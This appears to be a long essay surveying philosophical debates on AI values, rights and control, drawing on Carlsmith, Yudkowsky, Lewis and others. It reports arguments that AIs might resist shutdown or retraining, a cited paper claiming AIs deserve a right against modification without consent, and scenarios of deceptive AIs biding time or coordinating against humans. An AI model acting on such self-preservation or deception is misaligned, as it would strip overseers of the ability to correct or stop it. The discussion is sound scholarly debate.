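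Few people would be content to watch this happen, and Carlsmith deliberately sets aside the question of why the political system allows it. Governments already restrain people who have done nothing wrong, for example when they break up a monopoly or tax large inheritances. They do so partly because a group with enough power could later stop respecting everyone else. Carlsmith stipulates that this won't happen, but real governments would never have that guarantee. To protect everyone else, they could therefore limit how much power any one group acquires, without judging the value of paperclips.

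A commenter also questioned whether the trades were fair. If everyone can foresee that they will end with one group controlling the future, and others object to that, the trades may not be fair just because each one is voluntary. A customer who buys a cheap service from the paperclip-lovers gets the whole benefit but bears only a tiny part of the harm to the future, so people could reach a result that most of them dislike through trades that each was glad to make. That seems a good reason for collective rules, but it isn't evidence that the paperclip-lovers have attacked anyone.

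The example may also make AIs seem either too friendly or too empty. Another reader noticed that human paperclip-lovers reassure us because we imagine them having rival sects, heroes, friendships and children who find it all boring. Their values would keep changing, which might not be true of a machine built only to make paperclips. Someone else thought that paperclips make unfamiliar values look worthless by design. Mozart might have hated modern electronic music and still recognised its makers as musicians, and we might likewise find something to admire in what an AI cared about. Carlsmith cautions that he isn't predicting that misaligned AIs will resemble the sect.

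Carlsmith doesn't think respect for boundaries guarantees a good future either. Conscious beings could lose their property bit by bit through legal transactions until none of them were left, and love, joy and beauty could vanish without anyone breaking a rule. To prevent this, agents who care about these things need enough power to preserve them. So he thinks some steering is necessary, although liberal norms restrict how people may do it.

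### Whose wishes should a powerful AI serve?

If programmers could make an extremely powerful AI do whatever they wanted, they would have to choose whose wishes it served. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that it should serve the volition of humankind as a whole, which can differ from what people ask for. He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision, but Yudkowsky says that his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

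An AI built on this plan would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where those improved wishes agreed. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve. He says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, Yudkowsky wouldn't count the murder as part of what Fred wants. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, adds that after such reflection nearly all humans might agree that they don't want to become paperclips, even if they disagree about other things.

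Yudkowsky intended this as a starting point that could be rewritten, replaced or shut down according to humanity's improved wishes, not as a permanent government. At first he proposed that preventing something should take less agreement than pushing humanity towards one particular future, but within two days he decided that even this rule shouldn't be fixed in advance.

He wanted to include everyone partly because programmers are ordinary people with no right to a bigger say than anyone else, and partly because serving only themselves would give others a motive to fight over the AI. To find rules that didn't depend on his own opinions, he asked what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building such a machine and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. They wouldn't accept advice to adopt his values, and he wouldn't accept advice to follow the Qur'an. But each side could advise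 the other to distrust its present opinions and consult all of humanity.

Carlsmith argues that if these are good reasons for including all humans, they are also reasons for including some AIs. Suppose that by the time the programmers decide, people already live alongside AIs that are at least as intelligent as humans and matter morally, but have very different values. Excluding them because they aren't human would be prejudice in favour of our species. Excluding them because their values would make the future worse by our standards would be more principled, but the programmers could use the same reason to exclude many humans, and eventually everyone but themselves.

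Yudkowsky's discussion of a similar question about chimpanzees suggests a possible answer. He would start with the humans now alive and let their improved wishes decide whether to extend citizenship to others. But a small group of programmers could use the same reasoning to consult only themselves at first, confident that they would include the rest of humanity if that turned out to be right.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a similar point in reply to Carlsmith. Dai's strongest reason for keeping power from AIs with different values is that we can always give it to them later. If our descendants discover after a million years of moral philosophy that most of the universe should have gone to something else, it would be better if they still controlled it. Carlsmith answered that the same argument would also support programmers who empower only themselves, since they too could share power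 later.

Dai thought the cases were different. If programmers kept all the power, other people would have good reason to fear that they would never share it, and this would invite conflict. Individuals and small groups also have a poor record of solving moral problems alone, while humanity as a whole has made some progress. AIs haven't yet shown that they can make moral progress. Finally, the proposal was partly meant to avoid taking power from people who have it, whereas Carlsmith was discussing whether to give AIs power they lack.

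These are good reasons to be slow about handing power to AIs that have none. They become weaker once AIs own things, hold important jobs or can defend themselves, because excluding them would then mean taking something from them and would invite conflict. Another commenter suggested giving each being the share it would have had if nobody had seized power unfairly. A paperclipper would get some paperclips, but wouldn't get more by murdering people. This avoids rewarding aggression, though someone would still have to decide what a fair share was and how to count an AI with a million copies.

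An important difference between Yudkowsky's plan and liberalism is that the plan doesn't put anyone's rights beyond the reach of the collective. He worried that if 80 per cent of people were selfish even after reflection, they might vote to let anyone torture conscious minds on their own computers, or to exclude the other 20 per cent. A libertarian who questioned him found this alarming. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't wise enough to write a permanent list of rights and would get at least three in ten wrong. Instead, he suggested a "Last Judge", who could look at the expected result and refuse to start the machine but couldn't change that result. This protects people only until the machine is running irrevocably, and only if the judge recognises as a disaster something that most of humanity supposedly wants.

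### AIs that may not be conscious

Carlsmith is unusually open to extending tolerance and respect even to AIs that have no experiences, though some people would say that such machines can't have interests that matter. He suspects that our present idea of consciousness is too confused for so much of morality to depend on it. He also imagines aliens with a different idea of what makes a mind matter, who examine our brains and conclude that they lack the crucial feature. We wouldn't think this gave the aliens permission to ignore our wishes. Norms of cooperation also developed partly to help agents with different aims get along, which doesn't depend on whether those agents have feelings.

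He would still need a way to treat an AI differently from a thermostat. His best guess is to look at how sophisticated an agent is and whether it would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. This applies only to how we should relate to other agents. When deciding what kinds of beings to create with our own resources, he would care much more directly about consciousness, or whatever related property turns out to matter.

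One reader asked whether Carlsmith was giving possibly conscious AIs the benefit of the doubt or claiming that even a definitely unconscious AI could deserve respect. The first position is much easier to defend. Someone who is certain that a system has no experiences can still have practical reasons to bargain with it, as people do with corporations, but it is harder to see how they could wrong it. The fear of the paperclipper doesn't depend on this question, since a conscious paperclipper would be just as deadly.

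### Can tolerant agents hold their own?

Tolerance also has practical benefits. People like to live and work in free societies, and secure boundaries save resources that people would otherwise spend on fighting. Carlsmith gives the example of European scientists, some of them German, who worked on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis. Scott Alexander goes further and describes liberalism as Elua, a god of flowers and free love whose enemies keep suffering mysterious accidents. Carlsmith likes the suggestion that we value niceness partly because it has been powerful, but he isn't sure that it will stay powerful.

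Carlsmith hopes that a tolerant plan for the future could win allies among AIs. An AI that expected people to use it and then discard it would have little reason to help them, while one that could expect a fair share might prefer cooperating with them to rebelling. But such arrangements are usually useful when neither side can easily crush the other. Yudkowsky expects that either AIs or humans will have all the power. Carlsmith thinks there may be crucial periods when the two sides are close enough in strength for cooperation to benefit both.

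Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, listed reasons why others doubt that such a future could last, without endorsing their conclusion. He rejects the claim that only an AI that cares solely about the distant future could be powerful enough to invent new technology and improve itself, because humans are inventive while also caring about rules. He takes more seriously the worry that ruthless agents will win. An agent that cares only about results can keep its promises whenever a good reputation is useful and break them whenever it can get away with it, which gives it an option that an agent that also cares about keeping promises for their own sake doesn't have.

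Byrnes also thinks boundaries may be easy to defend only because human technology is still primitive. It might be much easier to build tiny machines that destroy everything than to build ones that respect property or stop the destructive kind. Cooperation could become less useful too. A person who wants allies has to be charming, generous or fair, but an AI could make more copies of itself, perhaps on computers it had taken from its rivals. Most humans who cooperate for years do so because they care about other people. The few who don't are usually too impulsive to wait for the ideal moment to betray everyone, but an AI might be able to wait.

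Byrnes wondered whether AIs could replace trust by reading each other's code, but he didn't see how an AI could prove that the code it shared was the code it was running. The researcher Carl Shulman described a way around this, in which two AIs openly build a third from scratch to carry out their agreement, then take turns handing it their resources in small amounts. Neither would have to rely on the other's word, and the third could check their secrets without revealing them. Dai credited the idea to Tim Freeman.

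This would make agreements between ruthless agents much more reliable, which would be good for humans if they were parties to them. Humans could join only if they had resources to hand over and could tell whether the new AI was what it seemed. Otherwise, the same method might help AIs cooperate against humans.

The ruthless don't always win among humans, even though they have options that others refuse. Thieves are outnumbered by people who would rather pay for police than live among thieves. So agents that respect boundaries don't have to be as ruthless as their worst rival, provided they notice its misconduct in time and are together strong enough to stop it. This fails if a dishonest AI can behave well until it is stronger than all of them. Another commenter thought this possibility could make tolerance fatal. Carlsmith agrees that liberals need hard power to defend themselves against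 agents who won't reciprocate.

### Rights as a means to peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein try to work out which legal rights would give AIs a reason to keep the peace. They recommend letting capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They don't base their case on whether AIs are conscious, and they point out that corporations, which nobody thinks have feelings, already have these rights.

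Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns AIs that are roughly as capable as humans, within a wide margin, and whose goals conflict with ours. Under present law, such an AI would be a company's property. An AI that shared 40 per cent of the company's goals would be worth much less to it than a replacement that shared 80 per cent, so the company would want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI would want to resist, and the government would take the company's side. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks, trying to disempower the other permanently, or leaves it alone.

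| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, fighting back gives 1,000 instead of nothing, and if it doesn't, a surprise attack gives 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although both would have preferred peace. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs. Threatening to punish AIs wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects humans to destroy it has nothing left to lose.

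Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs a right not to be deleted would be an unreliable way to keep the peace. In one version of their game, this right makes obedience worth 1,500 to the AIs while humans gain 3,500 by exploiting them. The AIs then do better by obeying than by rebelling, but only while the exploitation continues. If humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs would gain by attacking, so kindness alone may not make AIs safe. The peace is also fragile, because if a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer from humans to AIs can keep both sides content. Humans also might not be able to make a believable promise to honour the right for long.

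Trade can make both sides richer. People might give an AI computing power to use for its own ends in return for a cure for a disease. A single contract promising eternal peace would be useless, because no one would survive a breach to sue over it. But courts can enforce small bargains, and the gains from billions of them could eventually exceed what either side would get from a war. Owning property would let AIs keep what they earn and give them something to lose, so fines and other penalties could start to deter them. Salib and Goldstein don't think this requires giving AIs the vote.

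On their figures, each side gets 3,000 from peace. If trade adds the same amount to each side's payoff, but only while both keep the peace, it must add more than 2,000 to make peace better than a surprise attack. Even then, a side that expects an attack would do better to attack first or fight back. So trade can make a lasting peace possible, but each side also has to believe that the other wants it.

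The gains depend on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could remain true even if AIs became better than people at every task. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by paying the secretary to type, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. But this shows only that some trade is worth making, not that it would be worth more to a powerful AI than the land and energy humans use. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal is no panacea, and that AIs strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from it and risk nothing by attacking. The proposal would help most during the period of comparable power that Carlsmith hopes for, and people would have to use that period to secure something more durable.

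### Rights and the off switch

Critics worry that AI rights would make AIs more dangerous by preventing people from switching them off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts could handle this conflict as they handle conflicts between human rights, by balancing one right against another under fair procedures. This could allow people to shut down a dangerous AI without leaving AIs in general at their owners' mercy. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) makes a similar proposal, using the example of hate-speech laws, which limit free speech to protect other people.

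The answer depends partly on what kind of legal person an AI would be. A corporation is a legal fiction that lawmakers created for convenience. If AIs were instead persons with fundamental rights, a government recalling a dangerous model would have to respect those rights, whereas a manufacturer recalling a faulty car has no duties to the car. Supporters see this as an advantage because the legal process would make officials explain publicly which risks are unacceptable and what should happen next. An AI that expected fair treatment might also have more reason to cooperate than to escape.

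Balancing rights in court takes time, though, and a dangerous AI could act quickly. Police can restrain a man with a knife before any trial, and a judge can decide afterwards whether they were right. A similar rule for AIs would let people switch off an AI first and hold the hearing later, as long as they kept a copy they could restart. Some advocates of AI rights would still consider this unjust.

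*Against Coercion* (2026) argues for stronger rights, on the grounds that AIs that have to fake agreement with human values will never come to share them. It concludes that AIs need the right to modify themselves and protection from any interference without their consent. Companies would object that they own their systems, and the paper compares this to slave-owners' claims to own people. The comparison has force if AIs are persons, because ownership doesn't settle whether someone is a person. But societies also restrain dangerous people without their consent. Under an unconditional right against interference, humans could correct or switch off an AI only if it agreed, and an AI that meant to harm them would refuse.

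## Whether shaping the values of successors is tyranny

An AI with a right against modification could keep its values, but somebody would have given it those values first. In *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis (1944) objected to that earlier step, although he was thinking of human successors. He began with a school textbook in which pupils read that a man who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing his own feelings. Lewis feared that children who absorbed this would come to regard every value judgement as a mere feeling. He then asked what people who believed it would do if they could redesign human beings.

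### Power over nature as power over people

Lewis's examples of power over nature are the aeroplane, the radio and the contraceptive. Someone who buys a plane ticket hasn't gained the power to fly, since whoever controls the aircraft can refuse to carry him. Governments can also use planes to bomb him and radio to broadcast propaganda at him. Contraceptives give living people power over future ones, who have no say in whether they will exist. Lewis concludes that humanity's power over nature is always power that some people have over others, "with Nature as its instrument".

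Each generation has some power over the next and weakens its ancestors' power by rebelling against tradition. Lewis imagines a generation that throws off tradition and learns through eugenics and psychology to give its descendants any character it likes. Later people might have wonderful machines, but that generation would already have decided how they used them. Only a small minority of the generation would make these choices, so the conquest of nature would end with a few hundred people ruling billions.

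Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man*, thinks Lewis is careless about power. Someone who sells plane tickets gives customers another option, and everyone's power can grow at once. But Carlsmith agrees that new tools often create new ways to dominate people, and he finds Lewis's master generation uncomfortably similar to one that used advanced AI to lock in its values. Even if the whole world voted on which values should guide the future, the voters would be a tiny fraction of the people affected.

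Teachers have always tried to mould children, and Lewis is grateful that they have mostly failed. John Locke, for example, wanted children to have leaky shoes and no talent for poetry. Lewis thinks that future planners, whom he calls the conditioners, would succeed. He thinks it matters even more that they would reject the standard that bound earlier teachers as well as their pupils. He calls this standard the Tao, a Chinese word he uses for the objective morality that he thinks the world's traditions broadly share.

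A Roman father who told his son that it was sweet and fitting to die for his country believed it, and was giving the boy the best he had. Lewis compares him to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who thought the saying was false, but wanted his son to believe it because soldiers willing to die are useful, would be more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

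Lewis argues that the conditioners couldn't be guided by their sense of duty, because they would be deciding whether people should go on having one. He writes, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." Once they had dismissed every motive based on a claim about what is right, they would be left with whatever they happened to want, which would depend on things like heredity, digestion and the weather. He doesn't assume they would be wicked, and he allows that some of their impulses might be kind. But he thinks everyone else's happiness would depend on luck, and that nature would have conquered humanity, because natural impulses would rule the people who ruled everyone else.

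### Can anyone be moral without an objective morality?

Carlsmith complains that Lewis frightens readers with what would follow if there were no objective morality, but those consequences don't show that there is one. Lewis also doesn't tell people what to do if they find that there isn't one. Believing in it anyway wouldn't help, since a ruler who is mistaken about his authority is still a tyrant and is less likely to realize it.

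This is slightly unfair to Lewis, who does argue for the Tao in his second lecture. He points out that "this will preserve society" isn't a reason to do anything unless society ought to be preserved. Instinct can't supply the missing premise, because our instincts conflict and we need some standard for choosing between them. He infers that people who attack traditional morality always rely on part of it. But this shows only that moral reasoning needs moral premises. An anti-realist can agree and say that the premises are what she cares about.

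She can also dispute the claim that she can't use her values to judge those same values. Suppose she could make herself love cruelty instead of joy. Carlsmith says she could refuse because she loves joy now and can see what sort of world she would make if she stopped. She would be using her present values to judge what she should love later. This is no more confused than using the word "dog" to mean dogs today while knowing that you could use it to mean cats tomorrow. He adds that people can believe values are natural phenomena without treating everything as raw material. Many people with a scientific view of the world are vegetarians or art critics.

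The two men agree more here than they seem to. Lewis accepts that morality can develop, as long as the change comes from within. He contrasts a great poet, who changes a language in its own spirit, with a theorist who wants to alter its spelling for commercial convenience. Anti-realists who want to change their values only in ways they would endorse on reflection are attempting much the same kind of change from within.

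Lewis's warning still matters in practice, because a generation that can edit its values might remove the ones that would have stopped it from going further. Carlsmith considers it a very serious danger that people who treat values as material to reshape could ruin what was precious in them. He also thinks there is some chance that moral realism is true, and wants people to remain able to discover this and respond.

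### Creating Bill and rewriting Sally

Carlsmith's main example against Lewis is a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, a paperclipper. You can divert it towards a button that will create Bill instead. In a later version, the second person loves joy and beauty and very much wants to exist. Diverting the boulder changes which values the future will contain without changing anybody's mind. By contrast, if you broke into Sally's house while she slept and rewrote her brain to make her love joy, you would override the wishes of someone who already existed. Citing the philosopher Derek Parfit, Carlsmith says that our influence on future generations is nearly always like diverting the boulder, because it changes who comes to exist.

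One reader objected that Lewis mainly had a different kind of influence in mind. His book starts with a textbook, and schools change the values of children who already exist. The objection seems right about the textbook, but Lewis also discusses eugenics, so his argument covers both cases and Carlsmith's distinction answers only part of it.

Another reader thought the boulder example makes creating someone look too innocent. A person who loves joy and beauty is too complicated to appear by chance, so somebody must have designed Bill before you were offered the button, and any tyranny would lie in that designing. This matters for AI because developers do both the designing and the choosing. But it's hard to say whom Bill's designer has tyrannised, since no earlier Bill had wishes to override.

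Carlsmith doesn't claim that creating people is always innocent. A dictator could fill the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime, and none of them would complain. A servant designed to enjoy serving wouldn't complain either. So creating people can be wrong even if they are glad to exist with the values we gave them.

### Are people with chosen values free?

Jordan (2008), replying to Lewis in *The Invention of Man*, considers it a profound question whether redesigned people would be freer or more enslaved. Lewis assumes they would be less free because someone else would have decided what they wanted. Carlsmith disagrees because he is a compatibilist, meaning he thinks a choice can be free even though it has causes.

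He imagines giving Bill a machine that can make either joy or paperclips. Bill's creator chose him knowing that he would make joy, but nobody is threatening Bill, he can think for as long as he likes, and he makes joy because he loves it. Suppose you learned that a powerful being had created you so that you would want your present job. You could still resign tomorrow. If having a cause were enough to make a choice unfree, people whose characters came from chance would be slaves too, and it would be odd to blame the conditioners for making people unfree.

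Another reader suggested a subtler test. Suppose the creator looked through millions of possible people and picked Bill because he would make joy. If Bill had been inclined to make paperclips, he would never have received the machine. His choice can't change what the machine makes, only whether he is the one using it. If the creator had picked Bill for some unrelated quality, the result would have been up to Bill. On this view, it makes no difference whether a person or a natural process did the selecting. This may explain why it seems less controlling to hope for a kind child than to select an embryo that will vote for your party.

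One objection to C. S. Lewis is that, as a Christian, he believed God made everyone and didn't think this made God a tyrant. Lewis could answer that God is good, whereas the conditioners who shape later generations act on impulse. But that is a complaint about their motives, and it doesn't show that the people they make have lost their freedom.

### Persuading and conditioning

Carlsmith admits that anti-realists have real difficulty distinguishing moral argument from propaganda. If there is no moral truth for two people to discover together, an argument that changes someone's deepest values can look like another way of altering a brain. One safe rule would be to only help people see what follows from values they already have. Under this rule, you could help a paperclipper make more paperclips, but you couldn't try to interest it in happiness.

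A rule against teaching people values they would despise on reflection breaks down with young children. When a parent wonders whether to teach a child to share, there is probably no settled answer yet to whether the child would despise sharing on reflection. Carlsmith says that children are partly clay, and that adults are too, since friends, art and love change people in ways they didn't plan. If all such influence were tyranny, an anti-realist who hated tyranny would have to give up being a parent or a friend.

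Carlsmith relies on standards that people already use, such as whether someone agreed to an encounter that might change them, understood what they were getting into and was free to leave. It also matters how the influence works. He is happy for people to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons.

Moral realists need these standards too. A Christian can believe in moral truth and still condemn the Inquisition, and a Roman father who sincerely believed in dying for Rome could still do wrong by beating that belief into his son. Lewis compares the two fathers by whether they believe what they teach, but the pupil's ability to resist the lesson matters at least as much. One reader described this as whether people have a fair chance to resist. Artists influence people, but others can make rival art and the audience can ignore it. Someone locked in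 a room with propaganda tapes has no such chance, and neither does someone who can no longer notice that they have been programmed.

Carlsmith thinks it can be right to change someone's values by force. He imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children, and a bystander who has no bullets but could shoot him with a dart that would permanently make him kind, though the Nazi would never consent to it. Carlsmith thinks it is permissible for the bystander to shoot, and that he should prefer the dart even if he also had a bullet. But the bystander is justified because he prevents the murders, so he couldn't use the same dart on a law-abiding neighbour just because she liked paperclips.

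### The debate about designed children

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a similar objection to the genetic design of children in *The Future of Human Nature*, first published in German in 2001. He worried that people whose parents had selected their traits might be unable to see their lives as fully their own. They also wouldn't be their parents' equals, because they couldn't challenge and reject a genetic choice the way teenagers can challenge and reject their upbringing. Unlike Lewis, Habermas didn't base his objection on a moral order in the universe. He would allow parents to use genetic intervention to prevent serious diseases, because they can reasonably presume that the child would agree.

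Defenders of genetic choice, such as the philosopher Nicholas Agar, reply that we already let parents shape their children through schooling and upbringing, sometimes permanently. Children don't choose their genes even when nobody selects them, and genes rarely dictate what a person does with their life. For example, a child with a gift for music can become an accountant.

Habermas thought it mattered whether a trait came from chance or from someone else's intention. People may well feel differently about being tall by luck and being tall because their father wanted a basketball player, even though they are equally free to avoid basketball in either case. Carlsmith partly agrees. He thinks intentional influence seems more tyrannical than accidental influence, and that domination requires someone who dominates.

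The objection applies more strongly to AI in two respects. Developers try to choose an AI's values directly, whereas parents could at most select traits that influence a child's values. Developers can also keep changing those values long after they have created the AI. But Habermas could ask parents to leave a child's genes to chance, and an AI has no inherited character for its developers to leave alone.

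### Children, tools or people?

If an AI is only a tool, with no interests of its own, its makers can't tyrannise it. They can still use it to tyrannise other people, which is what Lewis feared from the radio. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, mention that even if AIs generally lack moral status, people may have reason to let them control some of their own values, because this could encourage them to cooperate. Alternatively, such systems might be too risky to create.

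If an AI is more like a child, its makers have to give it some values, but they also take on responsibilities. Carlsmith warns that it might be unhappy that it exists or that it has the values they gave it. They might fail to give it resources or rights they owe it, or discover that they don't endorse its values. He quotes Yudkowsky saying he wasn't ready to be a father.

One reader was less worried, arguing that an AI that is glad to exist has already benefited from being created. If its makers turned out to owe it more, the reader argued, they could compensate it once they understood ethics better. But they can't compensate an AI they have already deleted. The reader also asked why the makers should owe more to this AI than to all the possible AIs they never made. Parents, though, owe food to the children they have and nothing to those they never conceived.

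An AI might also be more like an existing person, and then training it could resemble rewriting Sally. Developers can answer that they are creating a mind with good values, not altering one with bad values, but this is a good answer only if they get it right the first time. Training consists of repeated adjustments, and Carlsmith finds it very plausible that an AI could acquire values along the way that it didn't want to lose. He says the field must then ask whether its methods are wrong in the way that brainwashing is. He doesn't say that they are, though he considers forcibly doing the same to a human an especially horrible kind of coercion.

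His example of the dart suggests that developers could be justified in retraining an AI that would otherwise kill people, particularly if they had no other safe and peaceful way to stop it. They would have much less reason to retrain one that already respected other people's boundaries, just to make it a better servant.

The same system might be a tool early in its training and something more like a person later, and nobody knows how to tell when that happens. This is a reason to shape an AI's values as early as possible. But developers often discover what is wrong with a system only by testing it after most of its training, when altering it may be hardest to justify.

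### Can anyone leave values alone?

People who object to shaping their successors' values could stand back, but other people would still shape them, and so would chance and natural selection. Carlsmith sees no reason why those other people should have a better claim to decide, and Lewis would presumably call them tyrants too. That leaves only the mindless processes, chance and natural selection. Carlsmith grants that these can't oppress anyone as a ruler can, which is an advantage. But he doesn't think it makes them better guides to the future, and he points out that people are part of nature, so their choices are natural too.

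However, people can influence the future without trying to control all of it, just as parents can teach a child to read without choosing all her books. One reader proposed that each generation should be free to undo what earlier generations decided, as long as it leaves later ones free to do the same. Even this rule would limit later generations, and it couldn't reverse something like extinction. Carlsmith similarly wants civilisation to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choices, and to make them through a fair, inclusive and politically legitimate process.

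Another reader thought hubris was a greater danger than tyranny, because attempts to redesign values will often fail. Societies push back, as when a government starts convicting people without trial and public anger forces it to retreat. Lewis similarly credited the "beneficent obstinacy" of mothers, nurses and children with protecting humanity from the educational schemes of Plato and Locke. But he expected the conditioners to have techniques that nobody could resist. An AI may likewise be unable to resist its developers if they can rewrite whatever makes it obstinate.

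## Whether the wish for mastery is a fault in itself

Lewis objected to the conditioners because they would rule other people. Some critics think wanting to master everything is a fault even if it harms nobody. People often judge each other this way in private life. A father who plans every minute of a family holiday, and sulks when rain upsets the timetable, may do no damage, but his friends could still say he had missed the point of a holiday.

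In *On green*, Carlsmith tries to explain what lies behind this kind of criticism. His title comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, which has five colours that some people use to classify temperaments. Green is the colour of nature, tradition and letting things be. One of his main examples is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who lets the rain fall when other wizards use magic to keep it off.

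People who don't share this temperament usually reinterpret it as something they already accept. They may take it for caution about interfering with ecosystems or traditions that people may not understand, concern for the rights of whoever is in the way, or a sensible response to weakness, since there is no point in fighting what you can't change. Carlsmith thinks all three are worth having. But arguments from ignorance and weakness lose force as people learn more and grow stronger, and he suspects that people with enormous knowledge and power would need something like Ogion's restraint even more.

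### Respecting a redwood

Carlsmith imagines someone casually cutting down a giant, ancient redwood for timber. This seems wrong to him. He thinks the person lacks respect, though he admits that he can't give a clear account of what this respect is. The usual explanations are that the forest might contain the next vaccine, that other people enjoy the tree, and that animals depend on it, but he has none of these in mind when he stands in front of a redwood. He also isn't thinking of the tree as conscious, and he finds talk of its rights strained.

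His other example is a visitor from an alien civilisation, billions of years old, who understands reality far better than we do. We should fear it and consider what we owe it. Carlsmith thinks we should also want to understand it on its own terms and care what it makes of us, instead of only judging its abilities and values by our own standards. He compares this to the respect of a sensible child, who knows that some adults are dangerous and can stand up to them, but still has a lot to learn from adults. The visitor wouldn't need to share our values to deserve this respect, though Carlsmith wouldn't extend it to abusers or exploiters.

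Anyone might listen to such a visitor for the sake of what they could learn. The redwood is a purer example of respect because it has no skills to admire and no values to share. But respect for a redwood is also close to the part of the temperament that Carlsmith doubts most. He notices that people feel this respect mainly for things that are big, old and impressive, and he thinks the feeling might not survive careful reflection.

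### Enjoying what you don't control

Carlsmith points out that people often don't want more control, which suggests that letting go is more than a way of putting up with weakness. Love, conversation, surfing and dancing with a partner all depend on something that responds in its own way. Few people would want a friend whose every reply they had written in advance. Carlsmith finds this preference unsurprising, because humans evolved in a world they always had to respond to and could never fully control.

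Some of the things people want disappear if they have too much power, which complicates the argument that almost any capable agent wants more of it. Carlsmith worries that even a very good future could lose some of these things, and asks what love would be if you could design your lover. He still expects such a future to be far better overall than the present.

An optimist could reply that powerful people can choose to leave some things alone, as climbers choose not to use a helicopter. That would preserve a good deal. But climbing when a helicopter is available isn't quite the same as climbing when there isn't one, and never calling it would take some discipline.

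### Finding out what matters

Carlsmith cares most about a third element, which he thinks caution doesn't capture. Someone can be well informed about the world without knowing what in it is worth caring about. In *On attunement*, he argues that the usual anti-realist account of rationality helps people get what they want but gives them little guidance on what to want. It can correct their factual mistakes, but beyond that it can only refer them back to their desires.

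Carlsmith uses the novelist Zadie Smith's account of how she came to love Joni Mitchell. For years, the music sounded to her like wailing. One day she hated it as usual in the car on the way to Tintern Abbey, walked around the ruin in the sunlight and began to hum. Now the songs make her cry. Carlsmith says that people often learn no new facts from experiences like this, but feel they have suddenly realised the importance of something that was there all along. People don't trust these experiences for their intensity, since hunger, lust and pride can be more intense, and few people would let those decide what their lives were for. He calls the receptive state in which this happens "attunement".

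If people learn what they value partly by being receptive, someone who decides in advance what everything is for loses one way of finding out that he was wrong. This seems a better argument against mastery than the redwood example, because it gives even people who feel no reverence for trees a reason, by their own standards, to leave room for things they didn't choose.

Carlsmith has a friend, a moral realist, who fears that AI developers will build minds that reflect their own philosophy. Such minds would pursue whatever they happened to want and never ask whether it was worth wanting. Carlsmith thinks his friend is too confident in moral realism, but he also thinks anti-realists can share the fear. He would like civilisation to keep adjusting gradually, as a plant grows towards light, rather than have a few people work out the right values and then implement them.

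Being receptive can also lead people astray. A first dose of heroin can make something seem overwhelmingly important, and a cult's new recruit may feel that he has come home. Carlsmith expects some AIs to be funny, gracious and better at understanding people than their parents or therapists are. He mentions a film in which an AI makes a man fall in love with her, then leaves him to die behind thick glass. So people who learn by being receptive to others still need to choose whom to be receptive to, and to keep the ability to walk away.

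### Gifts and snow

The philosopher Michael Sandel makes the best-known argument that the wish for mastery is itself the problem. *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004) discusses parents who might use genetic engineering to give their children better memories or stronger muscles. Habermas feared that such children would be less free, but Sandel doesn't think this is the main objection. He writes that "the problem is not the drift to mechanism but the drive to mastery."

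He asks parents to appreciate their children as gifts. We choose friends and spouses partly for their attractive qualities, but we don't choose our children, and he thinks this teaches us to welcome what we didn't ask for. Parents who selected a child's talents might lose this attitude even if the child were delighted with the choice. More generally, he wants people to remember that their talents aren't wholly their own doing. This matters politically because people who regard their success as partly luck have more reason to share its rewards. He thinks the idea of a gift is partly religious but that people without a religion can accept it.

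The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa thinks that mastery also defeats its own purpose. In *The Uncontrollability of the World* (2020), he argues that modern societies try to make everything visible, reachable, manageable and useful, and that the world then seems to go silent. He thinks people want what he calls resonance, in which something outside them moves them, they respond, and the exchange changes them in ways they couldn't have planned. Snow, for example, can't be ordered or kept, and would lose its magic if it could. Rosa doesn't recommend helplessness, because resonance requires a world that people can reach and respond to, and someone who is terrified can't experience it either.

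Rosa's claim is about what makes people's lives go well, so evidence could count against it. Many people seem happy with things they control almost completely, such as model railways. Sandel's claim is harder to test because he thinks mastery is the wrong attitude to a child whatever the results. That makes it hard to refute, but also hard to defend to anyone who doesn't already find it appealing. His own page for the book quotes a reviewer who called it "more a lyrical plea for reverence and humility" than a watertight case.

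### The grizzly and the virus

Timothy Treadwell approached grizzly bears with the openness these writers admire. He talked to them, petted them and said he would die for them. He refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp, and in 2003 a bear killed him and his girlfriend. Werner Herzog, whose documentary *Grizzly Man* is about him, saw no kinship or mercy in the faces of the bears Treadwell had filmed. A man who helped clear the site thought Treadwell had acted as if he were working with people in bear costumes.

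Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, even though they didn't see him that way. He contrasts Treadwell with Craig Foster, a filmmaker who befriended an octopus off South Africa with similar gentleness and came to no harm. Foster had much less to fear because he was more powerful than the octopus. Being gentle with a creature is no evidence of whether it is dangerous, and Treadwell could have loved the bears just as much while carrying bear spray.

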